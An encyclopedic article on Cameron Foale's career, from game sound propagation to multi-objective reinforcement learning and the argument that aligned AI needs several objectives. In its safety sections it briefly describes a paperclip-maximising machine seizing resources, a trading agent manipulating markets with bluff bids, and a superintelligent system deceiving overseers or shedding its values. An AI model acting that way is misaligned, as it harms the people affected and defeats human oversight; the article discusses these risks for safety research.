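# Cameron Foale's career and research on multi-objective reinforcement learning and AI safety

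## From game acoustics to head of information technology

Cameron Foale heads the information technology discipline at Federation University Australia in Ballarat, Victoria. He works on reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring high reward. He has argued, with his Federation colleague Peter Vamplew and the computer scientist Richard Dazeley, that a safe AI system should weigh several objectives against one another instead of maximising a single number. The three have also studied where methods for doing this fail. Foale's first research was on how sound travels through the rooms of a computer game.

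Foale's staff page at Federation University lists a PhD from the University of Ballarat, which he finished in 2010, and a Bachelor of Computing (Honours). The page does not name the university for the bachelor's degree, which may also have been Ballarat. The University of Ballarat became Federation University in 2014. Vamplew's Federation profile lists him as a senior lecturer at Ballarat until that year and as an associate professor at Federation from then on. Foale therefore returned to the university where he had taken his doctorate when he went back to academic work in 2014.

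### The Directional Propagation Cache

While still a doctoral student, Foale worked with Vamplew to propose a faster way to simulate acoustics in first-person games. Their paper, *Portal-based sound propagation for first-person computer games* (Foale and Vamplew, 2007), appeared in the proceedings of the Australasian Conference on Interactive Entertainment, held in Melbourne that December.

Sound in a building reaches a listener along many paths at once because it bounces off walls, bends round corners and comes through open doors. A game has to imitate this as the player moves, with very little computing time. Davari and Verbrugge (2021), in *Efficient 2D Sound Propagation in Video Games*, report that the audio system of *Hitman*, a stealth game from 2016, had one millisecond per frame and at most half of one processor core.

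Accurate methods need far more than that. Some solve the physical equations for sound waves. Davari and Verbrugge, citing Foale's 2007 paper among others, say that two of these techniques need so much computation that they suit only low frequencies. Other methods trace sound as straight rays. *Topological Sound Propagation with Reverberation Graphs* (Stavrakis, Tsingos and Calamia, 2008) mentions a ray-based system that took up to three seconds to recompute a full set of echoes, while a game typically needs between 10 and 60 updates a second.

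To get round this, Foale and Vamplew made use of the way many first-person games already divide a level into rooms joined by openings, or "portals". Their Directional Propagation Cache stores information about how sound travels from one portal to another, so the program can look it up instead of recalculating it.

If a gun goes off in a hall while the player stands in a cellar, and a corridor connects the two, the sound enters the corridor by one door and leaves by another. How the sound changes along the way depends on the corridor's shape and walls, which stay the same when the shooter or the player moves. A program that has stored the door-to-door result only has to compute the two ends of the path, from the gun to the first door and from the second door to the player's ears. It can use the same result if a dog barks in the hall a minute later. The player should also hear the shot as coming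 from the cellar door, which is presumably why the cache has "Directional" in its name.

Stavrakis and colleagues arrived at a related design at about the same time and acknowledged some similarities with Foale and Vamplew's. For a room with N portals, their system stores N² + 2N + 1 results: N² for sound passing between portals, N for sound from a source in the room to a portal, N for sound from a portal to a listener, and one for a source and a listener in the same room. A room with three doors therefore needs 16 results, however large the rest of the level is. If a program instead stored a result for every pair of source and listener positions, the number of results would grow with the square of the number of positions. Their system could play up to 30 sound sources at once and recalculated the echoes between 12 and 100 times a second. Those speeds support the general idea of treating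 rooms separately, but they were not measured on Foale's version.

The contents of any store of this kind go out of date when the building changes. *Hitman* also used rooms and portals, and Davari and Verbrugge note that its sound system relied on levels that mostly stay the same, though they do not trace the design to Foale and Vamplew. In *Rainbow Six Siege*, a 2015 shooting game, players can blast holes in walls during a fight, and its developers instead used a search for the shortest path between points placed around the map.

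The cache was probably also the subject of Foale's doctorate. Vamplew's profile at Federation University includes *The Directional Propagation Cache: Real-time Acoustics Simulation for Immersive Computer Games* among the doctoral theses he supervised, but gives no date or student's name. The title contains the method's name, Vamplew is Foale's co-author, and Foale's staff page describes his PhD as one in acoustics for virtual environments. The entry places the student at Federation, not Ballarat. But the profile also lists Federation for Vamplew's bachelor's degrees, which he presumably took before his 1996 doctorate, so it evidently uses the new name for old degrees.

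### Industry, posts and teaching

After his doctorate, Foale left research to work as a web and games developer in digital education, according to his Federation University biography. He returned to teaching and research in 2014 and joined the Federation Learning Agents Group, the university's reinforcement learning group.

By early 2023 he was Discipline Leader for Information Technology in Federation University's Institute of Innovation, Science and Sustainability, according to *2023 Session Information & Bio's* (2023), the programme of a conference for the partner institutions that teach the university's courses. On Friday 3 February he led a discussion there titled "Managing (panicking?!) current and emerging challenges to Academic Integrity". According to his abstract, it would cover plagiarism and cheating, the consequences for those who engage in them, and the role of technology in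 both making dishonesty easier and combating it. The abstract does not mention chatbots, but OpenAI had released ChatGPT two months earlier, and the "panicking" in the title suggests that he had it in mind.

The programme gives his title as "Dr" but lists other speakers as associate professors, so he was probably promoted to that rank later. Federation University's undated staff page lists him as Associate Professor and Head of Discipline, and a university staff list also shows him as head of information technology at the Mt Helen campus. A research profile at the university, most likely out of date, still lists him as a lecturer, two grades below associate professor on the Australian scale.

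His listed teaching areas are Understanding the Digital Revolution, World Wide Web Technology, and User Experience. These relate more to his years as a developer than to his research, and none is a machine learning course.

### Research outside reinforcement learning

Foale has kept up some work in acoustics. His research profile at Federation University lists the digital capture of stringed-instrument sound first among his fields of expertise. It also lists current projects on multichannel effects processing for stringed instruments and on using machine learning to reduce cross-talk, the leakage of one channel's signal into another. For instance, if a guitar has a separate pickup for each string, each pickup also registers the neighbouring strings, so an effect meant for one note also alters the others.

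A second strand of Foale's research concerns health data. He and his co-authors wanted a single measure of health based on the biopsychosocial model, which treats a person's health as a product of biological, psychological and social factors together. As part of that effort, they modelled people's reaction times with a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve that starts at zero and has a long tail to the right. It suits the data because reaction times cannot be negative and a few are always very long. Another paper examined whether the frequency of peaks in a person's heart rate could indicate biological stress. Foale has also worked on calibrating long-term weather data for studying Australian fire conditions.

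Two pieces of software return to the subject of games. SoniFight adds sound cues to existing video games so that visually impaired players can follow them. Caliko is a programming library for inverse kinematics, the problem of finding how a chain of joints must bend for its end to reach a given point, as when an animated character puts a hand on a door handle. It implements the FABRIK (Forward And Backward Reaching Inverse Kinematics) algorithm, which first puts the hand on the handle and then works back along the arm, moving each joint into line so that every bone keeps its length. This usually moves the shoulder out of place, so the algorithm puts the shoulder back and works outwards again. It repeats the two passes until the hand is close enough to the handle.

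### Rewards, policies and trade-offs

Understanding the rest of Foale's work requires a few ideas from reinforcement learning (RL). An RL agent is a program that acts in a real or simulated setting. At each step, it observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a reward, and the situation changes. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy over many attempts towards actions that have led to high reward.

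What counts is the reward over a whole run of the task, since a good move now may pay off only later. This total is the return. Designers often give later rewards less weight, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second, and so on. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 at the third step adds 8.1 to the return. Many RL methods estimate the average return that will follow each action in each situation, and the agent then takes the action with the highest estimate.

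In standard RL, the highest return is easy to identify because the reward is a single number, called a scalar reward, and so the return is too. Yet many tasks have more than one aim. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) cites, for example, the control of computing systems, where an operator wants high performance and low power consumption but cannot get the best of both. Multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) therefore uses a vector reward, a list with one number for each objective, which makes the return a list as well.

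Whether a result of 10 for performance and 2 for economy is better than 6 for both depends on how much each objective matters, but 6 and 6 beats 5 and 6 whatever the user's priorities. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative improves on it in one objective without doing worse in another. Choosing among Pareto-optimal outcomes requires a utility function, which turns the list of results for each objective into one number expressing how much the user values it.

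These choices matter for alignment, the task of making an AI system act according to what people want and value. A designer who uses a scalar reward has to settle every trade-off between people's aims before training starts and express the result as a single number. The most common formula is a weighted sum, which multiplies each objective by a fixed weight and adds the results, but it can rule out a sensible compromise altogether.

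A hypothetical delivery robot has three routes to choose from, each scored out of ten for speed and safety. The main road scores (10, 0), the back streets (4, 4) and the footpath (0, 10). All three are Pareto-optimal, because switching from one to another improves one score and lowers the other. The table shows the results under three different weights for speed, with the rest on safety, and under a utility function equal to the lower of the two scores.

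| Route | Speed, safety | Speed weight 0.3 | Speed weight 0.5 | Speed weight 0.8 | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 10, 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Back streets | 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Footpath | 0, 10 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

No other choice of weights makes the back streets score highest. If the weight on speed is w, the main road scores 10w and the footpath 10(1 − w). These scores add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, while the back streets always score 4. A user who would accept neither a dangerous robot nor a useless one has a clear preference that no weighted sum can express, but the "lower score" formula can.

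The problem arises because the compromise, at (4, 4) on a graph of speed against safety, falls inside the straight line that joins the two extremes. If the back streets had scored (6, 6), they would have been outside that line and had the highest weighted score for any speed weight between 0.4 and 0.6. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* cites a paper on this problem, *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*. Scalarisation means reducing a list to one number.

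A robot that tossed a coin each morning to choose between the main road and the footpath would average (5, 5) over many days, which is better than the back streets' (4, 4) on both scores. If the user cares about the long-run average, the coin is the better choice, because its lower average score is 5 rather than 4. But each day the robot would be either reckless or far too slow, and its lower score for that day would be 0. A user who cares about each trip should still send it through the back streets.

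## Working with Peter Vamplew and Richard Dazeley from 2014

By the time Foale returned to the university, Peter Vamplew, the co-author of his acoustics paper, had been publishing on MORL for six years. For his doctorate at the University of Tasmania, Vamplew used neural networks to recognise sign language, according to his author page on the news site The Conversation. He lectured in Tasmania from 1991, moved to Ballarat in 2005 and became a professor in 2023. On his website, he dates his part in establishing MORL as a field to 2008, the year he, Richard Dazeley and two colleagues published the paper on the limits of weighted sums.

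An older Federation University staff page, *Vamplew, Peter (Prof)*, lists Flinders University for his first degrees. The newer profile credits them to Federation, which now looks like a mistake rather than Ballarat degrees listed under the university's new name. The acoustics thesis is still very likely from Ballarat, since the profile lists Vamplew's Tasmanian students separately.

Dazeley was also at Ballarat in 2013, when he, Roijers, Vamplew and a fourth author published *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, a review of the methods then available. He is now a professor at Deakin University, also in Victoria. In *Richard Dazeley*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute, which works on threats to humanity's future, he describes safety as a trade-off with getting the task done, saying that a perfectly safe autonomous car "will never go anywhere". In one project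 without Foale, Dazeley, Vamplew and others built an agent that watches a person's reactions, apologises if the person seems displeased, and switches to a policy that suits them better.

Vamplew and Dazeley were the first Australians in the institute's community of AI safety researchers, which Vamplew joined in 2022. The university's announcement does not mention Foale as a member.

Vamplew co-founded the Federation Learning Agents Group (FLAG), which Foale joined on his return. The group became the Australian Responsible Autonomous Agents Collective (ARAAC) as its focus shifted and it took in members from other universities. Vamplew co-leads ARAAC, which by 2024 consisted of academics and students from Federation, Deakin and the University of New South Wales. Foale's older research profile lists only FLAG, but he is almost certainly part of ARAAC, since he and Vamplew share a safety grant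 for work with its members. Foale, Vamplew and Dazeley have also jointly offered a doctoral project at Federation University, *Q(σ) learning in multi-policy multi-objective reinforcement learning*, on learning many policies in parallel, each with a different trade-off.

### Steering between simple policies

The earliest MORL paper on Foale's publication list, from 2015, addresses the kind of choice the delivery robot faced. If the robot tosses a coin to choose between the main road, which scores (10, 0) for speed and safety, and the footpath, which scores (0, 10), it balances speed and safety only in the long run. Over ten trips, it has only about a one-in-four chance of taking each route exactly five times.

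Steering uses a running record of results, instead of a coin, to choose between policies. The agent first learns a few simple "base" policies, each of which always takes the same action in the same situation. It then compares its average result so far with the user's target and picks the base policy that will move the average towards that target. For a target of (5, 5), the robot alternates between the two routes. For (7, 3), it can take the main road whenever its average speed score is below 7 and the footpath otherwise. If it starts on the main road, it will take the footpath on the second, fifth and eighth trips, and its average after ten trips will be exactly (7, 3).

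Weighted sums miss the back streets, at (4, 4), but this does no harm here because a steering agent doesn't need that route. Any mixture that includes it does worse on both scores than some mixture of the other two routes.

As with the coin, the balance holds only on average across runs. Steering therefore suits a user who cares about totals, such as a firm watching its yearly fuel bill, but not one who needs each run to be acceptable.

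Many tasks also have no clear boundary between one trip and the next, so the agent must decide when to switch policies. A robot that changes its plan halfway along the main road may get neither route's usual score. In *Steering approaches to Pareto-optimal multiobjective reinforcement learning*, Vamplew, Issabekov and colleagues (2017) tested two algorithms that handle this differently. The first, w-steering, adapts earlier methods and needs to know which situations are certain to recur, such as a delivery robot's return to its depot. The second, Q-steering, does not need this information. "Q" is the usual symbol for an agent's estimate of the total reward that will follow an action, so the algorithm presumably uses such estimates to choose the most helpful base policy at any point.

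Both algorithms did substantially better than fixed policies that take the same action every time. Both performed well when given the recurring situations in advance, but Q-steering was significantly better without that information. This matters in practice because a designer often cannot predict which situations will recur.

The group also let users steer the agent. Users saw a picture of the available Pareto-optimal trade-offs and could move the target while the agent was still learning, which helps people who do not know what they want until they see the options. In a last demonstration, Q-steering controlled the battery of a home with solar panels. The agent estimated values with a general formula because a table with an entry for every situation would have been impractical. The test showed that steering could work beyond toy problems, but it was an illustration rather than a full comparison.

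### Deciding what to try

Steering assumes that the agent has already found good base policies. To find them, the agent must explore by trying actions that currently look worse than the best one, because its estimates may be wrong. An agent that always takes the best-looking action may settle on the first acceptable one it finds.

A University of Queensland textbook describes a simple approach, in which the agent acts at random for a set number of rounds and then sticks with whatever has worked best. This wastes time on actions that are plainly bad. Softmax exploration gives every action a chance but favours the promising ones:

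P(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(b)/τ)

P(a) is the probability of choosing action a, Q(a) is its estimated return, and the sum runs over all actions. The temperature τ controls how much the agent explores. All actions become almost equally likely when τ is high, and the agent nearly always chooses the action with the highest estimated return when τ is close to 0.

Vamplew, Dazeley and Foale studied how to use this rule with vector rewards in *Softmax exploration strategies for multiobjective reinforcement learning*, which appeared in 2017 in the same volume of *Neurocomputing* as the steering paper. The formula needs a single number for each action, whereas a MORL agent has a list of numbers. A utility function can turn the list into one number, but the choice of function also changes how the agent explores. The table shows this effect for the delivery robot at a temperature of 2, when the utility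 function is the average of the two scores and when it is the lower score.

| Route | Average score | Chance of trying it | Lower score | Chance of trying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 5 | 38% | 0 | 11% |
| Back streets | 4 | 23% | 4 | 79% |
| Footpath | 5 | 38% | 0 | 11% |

The robot knows the same things about the routes in both cases, but under the "lower score" formula it tries the main road less than a third as often. How often it tries other routes also depends on the scale of the scores. If the designer marked the routes out of 100 instead of 10 and left the temperature at 2, a robot using the lower score would leave the back streets less than once in 200 million trips. Designers of single-objective agents also have to match the temperature to the size of the rewards, but in MORL the right temperature can change whenever the user's priorities do.

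Some preferences do not produce a numerical score. In *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper that Foale co-wrote, Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024) give the example of a strict order of priority, such as putting safety first and using speed only to choose between equally safe routes. An agent can rank its actions by such a rule, but softmax also depends on how much better one action is than another, which the ranking does not show.

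The same paper cites the 2017 study for the finding that MORL agents may need to explore more than single-objective agents. One likely reason is that they have more to learn, because the best action can depend on what the agent has already collected as well as on where it is. In their own experiments, Vamplew and colleagues combined random exploration that decreased over time with "optimistic" starting estimates. They initially estimated every action's result as (12, 0, 0), which was worth 24 under their utility function. The best real outcome was worth 9, so each action looked attractive until the agent had tried it several times.

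Felten, Danoy and colleagues have since approached the problem differently in *Metaheuristics-based Exploration Strategies for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, using general-purpose search methods from optimisation.

### Human advice, air combat and NetHack

Foale's other work in reinforcement learning is mostly about making agents learn faster or in richer settings. Several of the papers that Federation University lists for him are about interactive reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from outside help as well as from its own rewards. *Human engagement providing evaluative and informative advice for interactive reinforcement learning* covers both evaluative advice, where a person judges what the agent has just done, and informative advice, where the person tells it what to do. If a robot at a crossroads can go four ways, "turn left" tells it which one to take, but "that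 was wrong" still leaves three possibilities.

*Persistent rule-based interactive reinforcement learning* concerns advice that the agent keeps as rules, so that people don't have to repeat it. For example, a robot told once to slow down near a school should do so at every school. Another paper proposes a way to evaluate such methods with simulated users. These can take part in thousands of trials, and the researcher can set exactly how often they are wrong. They may not behave like people, however, so human engagement is worth studying as well.

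Another paper on the list, *An Empirical Study of Reward Structures for Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, is about the choice of reward and uses simulated air combat. In an actor-critic agent, the actor chooses the manoeuvres, and the critic estimates how well things are going and corrects the actor. This kind of learning takes a lot of computing, and the choice of reward can slow it further. If a simulated pilot earns points only for getting behind the enemy aircraft, a beginner that flies at random may almost never earn any. Smaller rewards for closing the distance would give it something to learn from, but it might then learn to chase for ever without winning.

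NetHack is a dungeon game that displays its world in letters and symbols, and researchers use a version of it, the NetHack Learning Environment, to train and test agents. *A NetHack Learning Environment Language Wrapper for Autonomous Agents* describes software that presents the game to an agent in words. An agent built on a language model can then read that a dog is nearby instead of seeing the letter "d" on a grid. A companion paper on Foale's list, *Language Representations for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, points to a reason for doing this. An agent that has learned to avoid "a pit" in words may recognise the danger where the pit looks different.

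### Grants from defence and AI safety funders

Defence organisations funded much of the group's work before any safety charity did. Federation University's profile of Vamplew lists six grants that name Foale, with amounts presumably in Australian dollars. In the table, DSTG is the Defence Science and Technology Group, the research arm of Australia's defence department.

| Years | Project | Funder | Amount |
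|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2020 | Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Team Based Adversarial Games | DSTG | $45,000 |
| 2020 | Investigating Multi-Agent Learning with Multiple and Uncertain Objectives | DSTG | $20,000 |
| 2020–2021 | Modelling Adversary Intent Using Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning | DSTG | $97,431 |
| 2021–2022 | Analysis of Human-Machine Teams in Adversarial Environments | Air Force Office of Scientific Research (United States) and DSTG | $367,875 |
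| 2023–2024 | Development of software to support research in multi-objective reinforcement learning for AI safety | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $12,500 |
| 2023–2026 | Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for AI Safety | Founders Pledge | $126,500 |

The four defence grants total $530,306 and the two safety grants $139,000. The defence total gives little indication of Foale's own share, because more than two-thirds of it is the grant for human-machine teams, on which Dazeley is the first of seven named researchers and Foale the sixth. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley are the only researchers named on each safety grant.

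The first defence grant was a scholarship with the same title as the doctoral project of Budi Kurniawan, whom Federation University's *A/Prof Peter Vamplew* lists among Vamplew's students. It almost certainly funded Kurniawan's doctorate. The air combat study is probably part of the same project, because it deals with one of the "adversarial games" in the title.

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative is an American charity that helps university researchers who work on threats to humanity's survival. Its grant was for research software. Founders Pledge, a charitable initiative based in Britain, gave ten times as much. Federation University's *Improving the safety of advanced AI systems* (2024) rounds the sum to $127,000 and reports that the money would let Vamplew and Foale employ a research assistant to work on multi-objective methods. They planned to start with "very small problems" before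 moving to larger ones. One of the main ideas was the low-impact agent, which does its task while disturbing its surroundings as little as possible. Vamplew did not expect the group to build commercial systems, which he said big technology companies do. The group aimed to develop something workable, publish it and get the ideas out to industry.

The clearest product of this money is *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, an overview by Vamplew, Foale and colleagues from October 2024. They discuss how MORL could help AI systems serve people whose values differ, and they thank Founders Pledge, the Berkeley charity and the Future of Life Institute for their support. They review existing work and propose a framework but report no new experiments.

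Two more technical papers fit the plan. The 2024 paper by Vamplew and colleagues, revised in April 2026, tests MORL algorithms on problems with at most three decision points. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026), from the same month, uses two equally small examples to show that some MORL agents still need reward information after training. Both papers fall within the period of the Founders Pledge grant, and their problems are "very small", but neither names a funder, which would confirm the link.

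## The argument that aligned AI needs several objectives, 2018 to 2024

Foale and his colleagues argued for MORL as a route to safe AI five years before their first safety grant. They set out the case in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (2018), published in *Ethics and Information Technology*. Foale was the third of five authors, after Vamplew and Dazeley and before Sally Firmin and Jane Mummery.

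### The 2018 argument

The case rests on four premises:

1. As AI systems become more capable, people must constrain their actions to keep them beneficial.
2. The ethical, legal and safety frameworks proposed for this purpose differ, but all of them require a decision-maker to weigh several factors that may conflict.
3. A designer can express each of these frameworks as a utility function.
4. The usual way to use a utility function, which is to pick the action with the highest expected value of a single number, copes badly with such conflicts.

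The proposed approach, multiobjective maximum expected utility, therefore gives the agent a separate utility for each aim and lets it choose by a rule that need not be a weighted sum.

The first premise draws on a worry about machines that maximise one measure without limit. In a well-known thought experiment, a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up every available resource, because only paperclips count towards its score.

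A penalty for harm may not be enough to prevent this. Suppose a factory agent earns one point per paperclip and loses a million points for each person it injures. It will still injure someone if that produces more than a million extra paperclips. If it instead compares output only among plans that injure nobody, it will never choose a plan that injures someone, however many paperclips that plan would produce. This rule is non-linear, and it needs separate counts of paperclips and injuries.

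Part of the problem, though, is that the score has no limit, and a designer could fix that while keeping a single objective. A score that stopped rising after the first thousand paperclips would remove much of the incentive to take over the world. A list of objectives also doesn't protect anything its designer forgot to include. *Reward is not enough* (2022), a separate critique of reward maximisation, warns that an incomplete reward structure can lead to destructive or unpredictable behaviour, and a vector reward can be incomplete too.

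The reason for keeping ethical, legal and safety aims separate is that they can conflict. A self-driving car may have to cross a solid white line to avoid a child, and two ethical theories may disagree about the same case. If the designer combines the aims into a single score in advance, the conflict is no longer visible. With separate scores, the agent can look for a compromise and a person can see what it gave up. Somebody still has to choose how the agent compromises, which is itself an ethical decision.

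### "Reward is Enough"

In 2021, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, leading reinforcement learning researchers at the AI company DeepMind, published *Reward is Enough*. They proposed that perception, language, social skill and the other abilities that make up intelligence can be understood as ways of getting more reward. An agent that learned to maximise even a simple reward in a rich enough world might therefore develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities like a person's. Their example is an agent that earns one point for every round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might have to use tools, learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help and eventually found a company.

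The thesis is about what an intelligent agent is trying to do, and leaves open how. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), an interview about the paper, Sutton said that reward is enough to specify the problem, but that the agent still needs a model of the world to solve it. He cited DeepMind's game-playing programs, which learned subtle ideas about position and safety from the final result alone.

Sutton also argued that people who think they have several goals are choosing between strategies for reaching one ultimate goal. People make such choices all the time, he said, as when someone wants a fancy car and a nice house but cannot afford both. He called the single number his "null hypothesis", to be kept for as long as possible, but allowed that reward might turn out to have several dimensions. He had been blunter in 2015 after a talk on MORL by Foale's group, when, by the group's account, he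 told them that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

### The reply on intelligence

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough*, a paper with twelve authors, the last of whom is Foale. It makes two independent arguments, one about intelligence in general and one about safety.

The authors agree that a scalar reward can produce learning, imitation and the basic use of language, but they doubt that it can account for the rest of intelligence. Perception requires balancing the effort of gathering information against the harm of a mistake, and the balance may shift with the situation. A speaker may want to persuade someone without losing their trust. Social interaction also has different mathematical properties when each party has several aims. Standard one-shot games with a single payoff per player always have a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies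 from which no player can gain by switching alone, but games with several payoffs per player may have none.

Their biological evidence is that animals have many drives, which work on different timescales. Pain needs an immediate response, whereas hunger can wait for hours or days. Even salt has several signals, from taste receptors to sensors that monitor the blood. Some brain regions seem to convert different goods into a common currency, but the exchange rate varies, so food is worth more to a hungry animal.

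None of this refutes Silver and his co-authors. A single reward can also be higher for food when the animal is hungry, as long as the animal can sense its hunger. Vamplew and colleagues accept that evolution selects only for reproductive fitness and that it produced creatures with many drives, which is close to Sutton's own point. They respond that engineers who can write down several rewards should do so, rather than wait for an agent to develop them. That is sensible advice, but a single reward might still be enough in principle.

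### The reply on safety

The safety argument does not depend on the outcome of that dispute. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2023) put it most directly in *Scalar Reward is Not Enough*, a short conference version, which argues that even if scalar rewards are enough to create general intelligence, they are not enough to create AGI aligned with human interests. They were struck by how closely the pebble collector resembles the paperclip machine. Silver and his co-authors present the pebble collector's growing reach as a success and do not discuss the danger.

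The 2021 reply also gives a more everyday example, in which software agents trade locally generated electricity on behalf of households. An agent rewarded only for a comfortable home and a low bill may learn to submit bluff bids or manipulate the market, because its reward doesn't penalise either.

Foale, Vamplew and Dazeley made the safety case on their own in a post for an online forum of AI alignment researchers. There, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, considered what happens when a designer wants a non-linear trade-off, such as the highest speed that keeps safety above a threshold, but gives the agent only one number. They identified three difficulties:

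- The designer cannot tell whether a run has met the threshold until it ends, so the agent gets no reward before then and learns slowly.
- Where chance plays a part, the best next action depends on what the agent has already collected. It therefore needs an augmented state, which joins what it observes now to a record of its past rewards.
- The agent can maximise only the expected scalarised return (ESR), the average utility of single runs. Some users care instead about the scalarised expected return (SER), the utility of the average result.

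Under the "lower score" formula, the delivery robot that tossed a coin between the main road and the footpath has an SER of 5 but an ESR of 0.

### Folding the objectives into one number

Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert also favour multi-objective methods. A commenter on their related post questioned whether an agent that computes a vector V and then applies a formula S to it is doing anything different from ordinary reinforcement learning with the objective S(V).

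For a fixed formula that applies to each run, the reader is right. The reward does not even have to wait until the end of the run. After each step, the designer can pay the agent the change in utility:

reward at step t = u(total after step t) − u(total before step t)

If a robot's running totals for speed and safety are (3, 1), (3, 3) and (4, 4), the lower score at each step is 1, 3 and 4. The rewards are 1, 2 and 1, which add up to 4, the utility of the whole trip. This at least partly answers the complaint about slow learning, but not the one about memory. The robot still has to keep track of its totals, because a step that adds two points of safety is worth 2 at (3, 1) and nothing at (1, 3).

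Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, used the same construction in a more general proof. They worked out exactly which preferences a scalar reward can express, if the reward depends only on the agent's latest step. The preferences must satisfy five axioms:

- Completeness: the user can compare any two prospects, even if only to call them equally good.
- Transitivity: the preferences never run in a circle.
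- Independence: a preference between two prospects survives when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third prospect.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two possible futures multiplies the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that step.

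The fifth axiom fails for the robot with running totals, but it holds once those totals are added to what the robot observes. The same is true of a task in the slides *On Tasks and Rewards* (2022), "always go in the same direction". Either direction is acceptable, so the right move now depends on the agent's choice elsewhere, which a reward for the latest step cannot reflect. Precup and Singh, who co-wrote *Reward is Enough* with others, helped establish this limit.

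Independence matters more to the dispute. For example, a delivery firm might want as much speed as possible, provided that safety averages at least 5. It prefers the footpath, which scores (0, 10) for speed and safety, to the main road, which scores (10, 0) and fails the safety test. If each route is mixed half and half with the footpath, the first mixture is still (0, 10), but the second is (5, 5), which passes the test and is faster, so the firm's preference reverses. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that such goals break their axioms. A user who cares about SER can also break independence.

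The firm's wish seems reasonable, but a single reward could satisfy it without MORL. The firm could treat a whole year of trips as one run and reward the robot according to the year's totals, provided the robot kept a long enough record. Strict priorities are harder to capture in a single reward. If safety always comes first, no gamble that includes an unsafe route can be exactly as good as a slow, safe route, which violates continuity. However, few people hold such a preference consistently, since anyone who would accept no risk for the sake of speed would never send the robot out.

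The formal results therefore support much of Silver and his co-authors' position on what a scalar reward can express in principle, but they do not show that anyone can specify the right reward in advance or that it will stay right.

### Changing, explaining and reviewing decisions

The reader who raised the objection also saw two advantages in separate objectives. People can inspect the vector, and they can change the formula that combines its values while the agent is running. These are the best arguments for Foale's position, because both concern information lost by combining the objectives into a single number.

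If a robot learns with a weight of 0.8 on speed and 0.2 on safety, an estimate of 8 could stand for a route that scores (10, 0) or one that scores (7.5, 10). If the town later demands more safety and changes the weights to 0.3 and 0.7, the first route is worth 3 and the second 9.25. A robot that stored the pairs can recalculate at once, but one that stored only the 8 cannot tell the routes apart and must learn again from new rewards. In the forum post, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley also recommend learning policies for many possible utility functions in advance, so that an agent can adapt to changes in law or public opinion. They acknowledge that MORL generally takes more computing, especially with many objectives, and that its algorithms are less mature.

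Separate estimates also let an agent explain its choices better. It could report that it turned left because this halved the risk of hitting someone, though it took a few seconds longer, whereas an agent with one score could report only that left scored higher. The explanation is only as accurate as the estimates.

The 2021 reply combines these benefits in a "review and adjust" cycle. The agent learns a set of policies that are optimal for different utility functions, selects one and carries it out. An overseer then reviews the result, either after an incident or during a regular inspection. If the trade-off was wrong, the overseer can pick another policy without retraining. If the agent's estimates were poor, it needs more training, and if an objective was missing, the system itself has to be changed.

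Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot that gets loose in an automated factory. The factory's AI system recognises an animal but has never had to weigh animal safety against human safety, damage and production. It should ask a responsible person or shut down safely. If the parrot flies into the production line, the system may have to act at once and report the decision for review.

The cycle depends on an overseer who can understand the agent and an agent that accepts correction. The authors concede that a superintelligent system might deceive its overseers or be too complex for them to understand, though they think some oversight is better than none. Smith and colleagues add that an agent with strongly conflicting values might have an incentive to remove some of those values, and that more objectives may make its behaviour harder to predict.

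One commenter on the forum post asked what MORL offered beyond the obvious consequences of splitting a reward into several channels. Vamplew replied that a suitable single reward is very hard to specify, that the best trade-off may be hard or impossible to learn from it, and that the agent cannot adapt to values outside its current reward. Most of these benefits do follow from splitting the reward, but they are still worth having if designers neglect them. Another commenter liked the multi-objective approach but preferred to look for designs that do not rely purely on maximising reward.

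### People who disagree

In 2024, Vamplew and colleagues presented a paper on pluralistic alignment at a workshop of the machine learning conference NeurIPS. It deals with groups whose members would balance several aims differently, whereas a single user can decide on one balance.

In their fullest scheme, each objective represents a value, such as personal freedom or environmental impact. Each person has a utility function that reflects how much those values matter to them, and another formula combines everyone's utilities. One candidate, the Generalised Gini function, sorts the utilities from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the most weight. Another, Nash social welfare, multiplies the n utilities and takes the nth root.

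The table compares two hypothetical delivery plans for three residents. The Gini weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Plan | Residents' utilities | Average | Generalised Gini | Nash social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 9, 1 | 6.3 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| B | 6, 5, 5 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.3 |

Plan A has the better average but leaves one resident badly off, and plan B scores higher on both fairness formulas. The formulas give different results when residents use different scales. If the first resident marks out of 100 instead of 10, giving plan A 90 and plan B 60, plan A wins on the Gini formula by 12.3 to 10.5, but plan B still wins on Nash social welfare.

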